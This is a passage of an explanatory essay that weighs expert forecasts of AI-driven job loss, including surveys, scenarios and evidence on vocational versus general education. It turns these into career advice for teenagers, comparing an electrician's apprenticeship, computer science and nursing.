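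These men know their own unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when investors and customers believe them. Their forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not about employment, and Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early even about AI's abilities.

Robots could extend the change to manual work. Metaculus forecasters expect robots to begin displacing more warehouse workers by 2035, although exposure scores suggest such jobs are fairly safe. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues were more pessimistic about blue-collar jobs than white-collar ones. They expected skilled trades and industrial work to fall from about 13% of the labour force to 11% by 2050, and to 8% if AI advances very quickly. This weakens the case for learning a trade to escape AI, though the category includes factory work as well as plumbing and wiring. The forecast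 also depends on robots becoming cheap and reliable in places not designed for them.

### The July 2026 call to prepare

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Within days it had almost 2,000 signatures. The signatories warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time (full text in Axios, 2026). They mentioned both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards.

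In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years. Cunningham compares the situation to driving in fog.

The statement describes what could happen without giving probabilities, so people with very different expectations could sign it. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a figure that Karger and colleagues cite as the most sceptical view. He signed because he wants AI developers to build tools that complement workers. The signatures are evidence that many leading economists take a large transformation seriously enough to prepare for it, but not that most of them expect one.

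John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepts that AI might have big effects, but he objected to policymakers trying to steer it. He argued that they would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and that nobody had needed to steer the steam engine.

### Why the record contains so few independent tests

Many of the failed forecasts would have failed for the same reasons, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates of 47%, 14% and 9% all start from the same 70 judgements made in Oxford. Many recent exposure studies reuse GPT-4's labels from 2023, and most researchers take their task descriptions from O*NET. The tests also overlap, since most checks of the older forecasts cover some part of 2010 to 2021. Much of that period was a long recovery from the financial crisis, when employment grew in most occupations.

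If the errors of *n* forecasts all correlate with one another at *r*, the forecasts' average is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. Ten forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for automation forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small because they share labels and a decade.

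Earlier alarms add few more tests. Handel's history for the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes three waves of concern about computers, but the one that began in the late 1980s was mainly about widening pay gaps. That leaves two waves of concern about mass job loss, one in the 1960s that has ended and one that is still under way. Even three false alarms would prove little, because if each had an even chance of being right, all three would be wrong one time in eight.

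The better evidence that the next twenty years will resemble the past is that the economy has absorbed new technology for generations without a lasting rise in unemployment. But those earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, so the record cannot show what happens when one technology spreads across most kinds.

None of the forecasts that researchers have checked was about the AI systems of 2026. The 2013 scores predate generative AI, and the 2023 labels describe a much weaker chatbot. Forecasters overestimated how fast jobs would disappear, but several underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, including the experts surveyed in spring 2026.

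### What the expert surveys report

Karger and colleagues asked people to judge which of three scenarios would best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

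| Average probability for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The survey closed in February 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so their software abilities may already be close to the slow scenario for 2030.

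The economists then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62% in February 2026.

| Economists' median forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for all scenarios | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | about 59% | 55.0% |

Most of the expected fall comes from ageing, even though the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario, based on a comparison of the last two rows. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists expected unemployment of about 6% even in that scenario, well below Amodei's 10% to 20%.

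Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more willing to take part.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a separate monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and the public. In spring 2026, participants forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was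 2047. These dates are decades later than Hassabis's, partly because his definition does not require the system to be cheap or commercially available.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

People facing an ordinary risk don't know what will happen to them, but they know the possible outcomes and roughly how often each occurs. For example, between 1999 and 2018 about 9% of American jobs were in occupations that shrank by a quarter or more per decade. If the next decade follows the same pattern, a student who takes a job at random has about a 9% chance of being in such an occupation.

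Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. The future of software development is an example. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* lists software developers among the occupations that forecasters expect to shrink most by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow at twice the average rate over the same period. Past frequencies cannot show which forecast is right, because the answer depends on how much more software people will buy and how much of the work will still need a person.

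The surveys' average probabilities, such as the economists' 14% for rapid progress, can hide how little people agree. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ran from about 17% to 60%. Karger and colleagues also found that forecasters disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Some respondents doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure after radical change, or that the United States would still exist, so forecasters also disagree about which outcomes to consider.

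Short-term forecasts are easier. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found in mid-2026 that its panel of economists expected unemployment of about 4.4% by mid-2027, with the most optimistic quarter near 4% and the most pessimistic near 4.7%. This agreement covers only one year, and a teenager may work for fifty years.

### Three futures to reason with

The survey's percentages are for scenarios about what AI can do in 2030, so they don't apply to the three futures below, which describe what happens to work.

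In the first future, change is slow and happens mostly within jobs. In 2045, accountants still check accounts and advise clients, but AI prepares the accounts. This future is closest to what the economists expect overall and to the official ten-year projections. Some occupations would still collapse, as some always have, and pay and working conditions could worsen in others, as they have for many translators.

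The second future is a fast loss of entry-level office work. Firms keep their experienced staff and stop recruiting beginners, so total employment changes little while school leavers and graduates struggle to get started. The 19% employment gap that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports for young workers in exposed jobs could be the beginning of this. The first round of Metaculus forecasts predicted that by 2035 the most exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2%, the least exposed would grow by 4.6%, and unemployment among new graduates would rise from 6% to 12%. It also predicted that total employment would fall by about 3% by 2035, and the forecast has since moved to a 4% fall. It is unclear how long firms could continue like this. If AI cannot replace senior staff too, firms will eventually run short of experienced people and have to train beginners again.

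In the third future, AI can do most paid work, including much of the physical work, at a lower cost than people. Growing demand would no longer protect most jobs, though people might still work where customers want a person or the law requires one. Economists are least sure about this future. Their typical range for labour force participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario is 45.5% to 61%, and the lower figure would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which the economy grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. A person's living standard would then depend less on their occupation than on what they owned and what the government provided.

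The expert panel's dates for AGI are 2039, 2050 and 2065, when someone who is 15 in 2026 will be 28, 39 and 54. She might train while jobs are changing slowly, look for her first job when few firms are hiring beginners, and be in the middle of her career when AI becomes able to do most of what she was trained for.

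## What to tell a teenager

Between 15 and 18, most young people decide which school subjects to keep, whether to start an apprenticeship or go to university, which field to enter and how much to borrow. Forecasts matter most for decisions that are hard to undo.

| Decision | Usual age | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a school subject | 15 to 16 | Catching up later, which is hardest in maths because each year builds on the last |
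| Starting an apprenticeship | 16 to 19 | Starting again, though she keeps the wages she earned |
| Choosing a degree subject | 17 to 19 | Little in the first year, extra semesters and fees after that |
| Borrowing | 18 onwards | Repaying the loan, since a change of plan doesn't cancel it |

Workers often leave the trade they trained for. Microeconomic Insights' *When Training and Work Don’t Match* describes a 2026 study of German social security records by the economist Dita Eckardt. About 40% of people with an apprenticeship worked outside the occupational group they had trained in, ranging from 19% of trained office workers to almost 45% of trained craft workers. Lacking the training for their occupation reduced people's earnings by about 14%, and a substantial gap remained after 20 years.

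The 14% penalty is relative to colleagues who trained in the new occupation, so a carpenter who moves into sales may still earn more than he did before. Eckardt's results suggest that most people who switch do so because they learn about better pay elsewhere or about their own preferences, not because they can't find work in their trade. The penalty is smaller when the new job involves similar tasks, so a teenager should ask before signing up which related jobs the training would also help with.

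Some degrees are as specific as an apprenticeship. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) found that 58% of American computer science graduates aged 23 to 26 in full-time work had computing jobs. No occupational group included more than 10% of the biology and social science graduates.

Teenagers who ask about AI mostly hear that they should avoid jobs exposed to it, follow their interests, prepare for a world with little paid work, or build general skills.

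### Avoid exposed jobs

Hinton's version of this advice is "Train to be a plumber", because he thinks AI will take a long time to get good at handling physical things (CP24, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicts that AI will create hundreds of thousands of jobs, including for people who like to make things with their hands (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). Huang has an interest in people welcoming data centres, because Nvidia sells the chips that fill them.

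Job adverts offer some support. Cedefop found that vocational occupations' share of online vacancies in the EU fell from above 36% in 2019 to below 33% in mid-2022, then climbed back above 36% by early 2025. Over the same period, mechanics and construction trades gained share, while software developers and sales professionals lost it. But a share can rise just because other hiring has slumped, and Cedefop says a recovery in building and manufacturing after the pandemic may have contributed.

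Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, thinks the advice will only help for a while. He told an interviewer that companies will collect more data as they deploy more robots, so physical jobs will go too, only later (Fortune (2025)). He may well be right, but the delay matters a lot to a 16-year-old. If a trade lasts twenty years longer than an office job, she can earn and save during the years when she most needs to.

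The advice is also hard to follow in practice because teenagers can't easily tell which jobs are exposed. Published scores disagree about paralegals and economists, and teenagers can't judge exposure by training route either. FE Week's *Higher-level apprenticeships ‘most exposed’ training route to AI advancement* reports British government research in which people with higher-level apprenticeships worked in some of the most exposed jobs, usually in accounting, professional services and IT. Exposure is therefore more useful for choosing between two jobs a teenager would like equally than for ruling out a whole field.

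### Follow your interests and ignore the forecasts

The weak record of the automation scores somewhat supports this advice. Forecasts can also scare people away from work they would have done well. *My message to young people is simple* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found fears about AI were putting young people off careers in science and technology.

David Mollica, who runs an American careers charity, starts from what a child enjoys, though he doesn't reject forecasts altogether. In Mollica (2026), *The American dream will die if we don't prepare kids for work*, he suggests exploring fields instead of job titles. A child who likes computers may find a future in information technology even if web developers disappear, and one who likes building things may do well in construction even if 3D printers put up the houses. Some evidence suggests that preferences matter for pay as well as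 happiness. In Finland, Silliman and Virtanen (2022) found that vocational education raised incomes more for pupils who had said they preferred it.

Teenagers can only be interested in jobs they have heard of, and many name the same few popular ones. The OECD found that 11% of boys but only 1.5% of girls expected to work in information technology. Telling girls to follow their interests will mostly lead them to jobs they already see around them. Ignoring all forecasts also throws away information, because official projections do somewhat better than guessing.

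A sensible compromise is for a teenager to choose a field by interest and use forecasts to compare occupations within it. The Dutch pupils who saw job forecasts mostly used them this way. This works better if she has first met people whose jobs nobody in her family has.

### Prepare for a world with little paid work

Careers advisers rarely give this advice, but some of the people who built modern AI come close to giving it. Bengio, for example, expects machines to be able to do all work eventually. The US senator Mark Warner warned that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). The rate was about 5.7% in early 2026.

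The advice is hard to follow because nobody knows what would help. Hinton says a government basic income would not be enough because it "won't deal with human dignity" (Fortune). If he is right, people would also need something worth doing and others to do it with. A 16-year-old can't do much about government policy except vote when she is old enough.

Acting on the prediction is also risky, because someone who skips training and then turns 40 in an economy that still runs on jobs will find the mistake very hard to repair. For this reason, the only preparations that make sense are those that require little sacrifice and are worth having even if paid work continues, such as borrowing little, saving early, keeping up friendships, and learning to cook, play music or fix things. The prediction is also a reason to prefer training that brings benefits soon, because the longer they take to arrive,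 the more likely it is that something will have changed first.

### Build general skills and keep options open

Universities and education experts often give this advice. CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare* reports the argument that AI makes critical thinking and communication, which the liberal arts teach, more valuable. Employers seem to want such skills even in entry-level staff. Mollica cites a PwC analysis of more than a billion job adverts, which found that exposed entry-level jobs were seven times more likely to ask for skills usually expected of senior staff, such as leadership. If nobody can say which specific skills will last, it seems safer not to rely on one.

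Language models write clearly and analyse documents well, so a general education can lead to the most exposed work. "Critical thinking" is also vague, and some employers need a specific skill, such as boiler repair. Defenders of general education can reply that general skills are valuable mainly because they help people learn the next job. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether people with a general education do better later in life, when the skills they started with are out of date.

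### Whether specific skills lose their value

*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used survey data from the mid-1990s to compare employment among men with general and vocational educations in 11 countries. General education prepares pupils for further study, and vocational education prepares them for particular occupations. At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap shrank by 2.1 points every ten years, so men with a general education were more likely to have a job after about age 49, or 54 after adjusting for literacy scores.

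The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, which rely most on apprenticeships. Older men with a general education were also more likely to get further training, which may explain part of their advantage. In Austria, among people who had lost their jobs because a plant closed, blue-collar workers, who had more vocational training, were more likely than white-collar workers to be in work when young but less likely after 50.

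The main weakness is that Hanushek and colleagues compared men of different ages at one moment. They allowed for several differences between the generations, but they still had to assume that men who were 25 in 1995 would fare at 55 as men who were 55 in 1995 did.

Silliman and Virtanen dealt better with differences between the people who choose each route. They compared Finnish applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs, who were very similar. Getting into the vocational track raised these applicants' annual income at least into their mid-thirties, and the researchers think the gain is unlikely to turn into a loss before retirement. This result applies to pupils near the cut-off, so it is a poor guide for the strongest students. On average, Finns from the general track overtake those from the vocational track in income at 27 or 28, and the vocational group earns about €4,000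 a year less at 33, although the two groups may have differed before they started, as the researchers explain on VoxEU, an economics site.

*Variation in employment inequality between workers with vocational and general education* (2026), the newest test, covers more than a million yearly observations of workers in Australia, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK. It finds the late-career disadvantage mainly among people with vocational qualifications from higher education. Among people whose highest qualification is from secondary school, vocational graduates often do as well as or better than general graduates throughout their careers. Decker, Bol and Kruse (2023) found that vocationally trained Germans change occupation less often than others only in the first half of their careers, so they don't appear to get stuck later. *(Un)equal careers* (2026), a doctoral thesis, also questions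 whether specific skills are the main reason the careers of vocational and general graduates differ.

The late-career penalty is therefore a weak reason to turn down a good apprenticeship. Even if Hanushek and colleagues are right, it wouldn't affect someone who is 16 now until about 2059, and nobody has a useful forecast for that date. Training can also keep up with technology. *Expertise at Work* (Lipowski, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) documents five decades of updates to Germany's legally binding training curricula. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, notes that Switzerland has recently added apprenticeships for solar installers and "digital business developers".

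Deming and Noray compared job adverts from 2007 and 2019 and found that American graduates' skills go out of date fastest in computing. In 2019, 47% of computing and mathematical adverts listed at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007, compared with under 20% in education and law. About 16% of the computing adverts from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for web animation.

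In Deming and Noray's model, pay rises as workers learn and falls as their skills become obsolete. Earnings in year *t* are *w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1), where *w* is the career's pay rate, *H* is what a worker learned in school, *a* is what she learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose *H* is 10 and *a* is 1. After ten years, her pay has risen by 81% if 1% of tasks change each year, but by only 47% if 3% do.

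Actual pay follows this pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more by age 50, which is still a large advantage. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees, since graduates of these subjects who worked outside computing and engineering saw their advantage grow with age.

Early pay in computing still looks good. The median was $90,000 in 2024, compared with $55,000 for all recent graduates (Cooper, *Should you still major in computer science?*). A survey of 150 organisations projected starting pay of $81,535 for the class of 2026, up nearly 7% in a year (Fortune, 2026). But Wilkie-Rogers (2026), in *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark*, finds that the starting premium is converging with those of other technical subjects. These figures cover only the first years of work, so they don't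 measure whether AI makes the advantage fade faster afterwards. The advantage might fade faster, because the PwC analysis found skills changing more than twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in less exposed ones.

### An electrician's apprenticeship, computer science or nursing

A 16-year-old American who gets good marks and likes solving practical problems might be choosing between an electrician's apprenticeship, a computer science degree and nursing. The table compares these options under the three futures: slow change within jobs, a fast loss of entry-level office work, and AI that can do most paid work.

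| | Slow change | Few entry-level office jobs | AI does most paid work | What keeps most of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Steady work that rises and falls with construction | Good, though more people may train for it and hold down pay | Lasts until robots can wire old buildings cheaply | Wages during training, little debt, a skill she can use at home |
| Computer science | Highest early pay, with constant relearning | Hardest first job to get | Probably among the first to go, and any loan remains | Maths, and the ability to use computing in another field |
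| Nursing | Steady demand from an ageing population | Little affected, with more competition for training places | Patients or the law may still require a person for part of the work | A licence, knowledge of health, experience of caring for people |

A robust choice is one that turns out acceptably in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. By that standard, nursing is slightly ahead because it combines physical work, legal rules and growing demand. Hinton says there is almost no limit to how much health care people would use if it cost them nothing. The electrician's apprenticeship is close behind and costs much less. But electricians' work depends more on construction, and economists expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink as a share of the workforce by 2050.

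Computer science has the widest range of outcomes. It is probably the best paid of the three if change is slow, but it could be the worst if firms stop hiring beginners. A student who loves programming can still choose it and reduce the risk by picking a cheaper college, doing paid work in the holidays so that she doesn't graduate as a complete beginner, and combining computing with a field such as health or energy.

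Deming and Noray's measure of how fast the skills needed in a subject's jobs change puts the subjects in a similar order. Computer science scores 4.06, electrical and mechanical repair 2.83 and health 2.52, compared with 3.01 for the average occupation. These scores cover graduates, not apprentices, and may understate change in health, where workers can learn new skills through training without those skills appearing in job adverts.

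She doesn't have to choose at 16. If she keeps taking maths and a laboratory science, all three options stay open, and American electrical apprenticeships usually start at 18. The most useful thing she can do now is spend a day with an electrician and another on a hospital ward, and write a small program that somebody else will use. She may find that she hates one of them, and a career that is robust to automation is of little use to her if she leaves it after two years.

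### What it costs to keep options open

The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Value to a Degree* quotes a writer who says that a 17-year-old who goes to college has to delay gratification "until age 35 or later". To see why it takes so long, suppose an apprentice earns an average of $35,000 a year for four years, while a student earns nothing and borrows $15,000 a year. At 22 the student is $200,000 behind, ignoring tax and interest. How soon she catches up depends on how much more she earns with her degree.

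| After graduation | Age when she catches up |
|---|---|
| She earns $20,000 a year more than the electrician at once | 32 |
| She earns the same for two years, then $20,000 more | 34 |
| She earns $10,000 a year more | 42 |

A weak market for beginners or a smaller premium can therefore delay the payoff by years. Wealthy parents can support their daughter through a bad start, pay for a second course or let her live at home while she looks for work. A student without that help has to get more of her decisions right the first time, so keeping her options open depends more on her first choices.

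Poorer students also start with less information. The OECD found that one in three disadvantaged students expected to work in a job that often needs a degree but did not expect to go to university, compared with one in five of all students. Low-performing students from rich families were more likely to expect to get a degree than high-performing students from the poorest families. Disadvantaged students were also less likely to have met employers through job fairs, workplace visits or placements.

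An adviser can help most by explaining what each option costs as well as its prospects, and by looking for inexpensive ways to keep options open. Some employers pay for degrees, and some apprenticeships count towards a later qualification. Keeping a school subject or talking to someone who does the job costs nothing extra. The OECD suggests that employers ask their staff to volunteer an hour a year to talk to young people about their work.

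### What to say

Most young people don't need another warning. Yoder reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 73% of American adults under 30 said AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. They need help separating what researchers know from what they are guessing. A teacher could put it like this:

> Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs where AI can do a lot of the work, such as programming and customer service. Young people who already have those jobs are no more likely than before to lose them. Some economists think AI caused much of the drop in hiring, while others point out that it started before ChatGPT. Forecasts about single jobs have often been badly wrong, and forecasters disagree about whether there will be more or fewer programmers in ten years. Nobody can tell you which jobs people will be doing in 2050,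 or how well robots will work by then. For now, I'd keep maths and visit two workplaces before the summer, and we'll look at this again before you apply for anything.

Advice to a teenager can include numbers if they come with a range. Research on how people react to uncertain figures has found that giving a range reduces trust only slightly. For example: "The US government expects customer service jobs to fall by about 5% by 2035. Its forecasts for jobs like this have missed by about 15 points on average, so a fall of 20% or a rise of 10% wouldn't be unusual."

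*The role of AI use and AI training in school-to-work transitions* (Theiler, Palffy and Backes-Gellner, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,347 users of a Swiss apprenticeship website. Adverts that stressed the use of AI made teenagers less keen to apply for jobs in IT support and medical assistance. Adding a promise of AI training removed the effect in IT support and reduced it in medical assistance. Neither change made a detectable difference for office jobs. A teacher who mentions that a job uses AI should therefore also say whether the employer teaches people to use it.

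Some common sentences do more harm than good:

| Avoid | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "This job has a 90% risk of automation." | She will hear a 90% chance of losing the job, and another method would give another number | "AI can already do these parts of the job. A person still does these." |
| "It's AI-proof." | Nobody can promise that for a fifty-year career | "AI does little of this work today. Check again before you finish training." |
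| "Apprenticeships are safe." | Some lead to highly exposed office jobs | "Ask what people do all day once they qualify." |
| "This always works out." | Total employment recovered after past scares, but many miners and farm workers did badly | "There have been new jobs so far, but some people had a hard time getting to them." |
| "Keep your options open." | It hides the price | "This is what it costs to wait another year." |

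Teachers can still use risk websites with pupils. Poth (2026), in *Career Readiness In the Age Of AI*, describes looking up jobs with her class on Will Robots Take My Job and then discussing why each one got a high score. This gets pupils talking about the tasks in each job. Looking up the same job on a second index would also show them that indexes can give the same job different scores.

Any plan also needs dates for checking it. Sensible times are before choosing subjects, before signing a contract or a loan, at the end of the first year of training, and a year before finishing. Daily news about AI is a bad reason to change course, but some events should prompt a review at any time:

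- local employers stop taking beginners in the field, or start taking many more;
- the cost of the course changes, or a grant falls through;
- she finds out that she dislikes the work itself.

At each review, the main question is what the teenager can still change easily. A first-year student can switch subjects, while someone a year from finishing her training should usually complete it and look for a related job.

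### Whether hedged advice is any use

A parent could object that this advice amounts to "it depends". A 16-year-old has to pick something, and confidently telling her to become a nurse at least gets her started. Some evidence supports this objection, since teenagers who are uncertain about their careers tend to have worse jobs later.

But advice can be firm even when the future is uncertain. In any of the three futures, it is a mistake to drop maths at 16 because computers can do it, to borrow $96,000 for a course that leads to one kind of job, or to sign up for a trade without having watched anyone do it. Confident advice can also hurt students when it is wrong, as many who learned to code are finding out.

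Hedged advice is useless if it is the same for every student. The girl in the example has good marks and likes practical work, so she should seriously consider nursing and the electrician's apprenticeship before computer science, especially if her family can't help with money. A boy who has been writing software since he was 11 and can live at home during college has good reason to choose computer science, as long as he keeps his debts small and starts paid work early.
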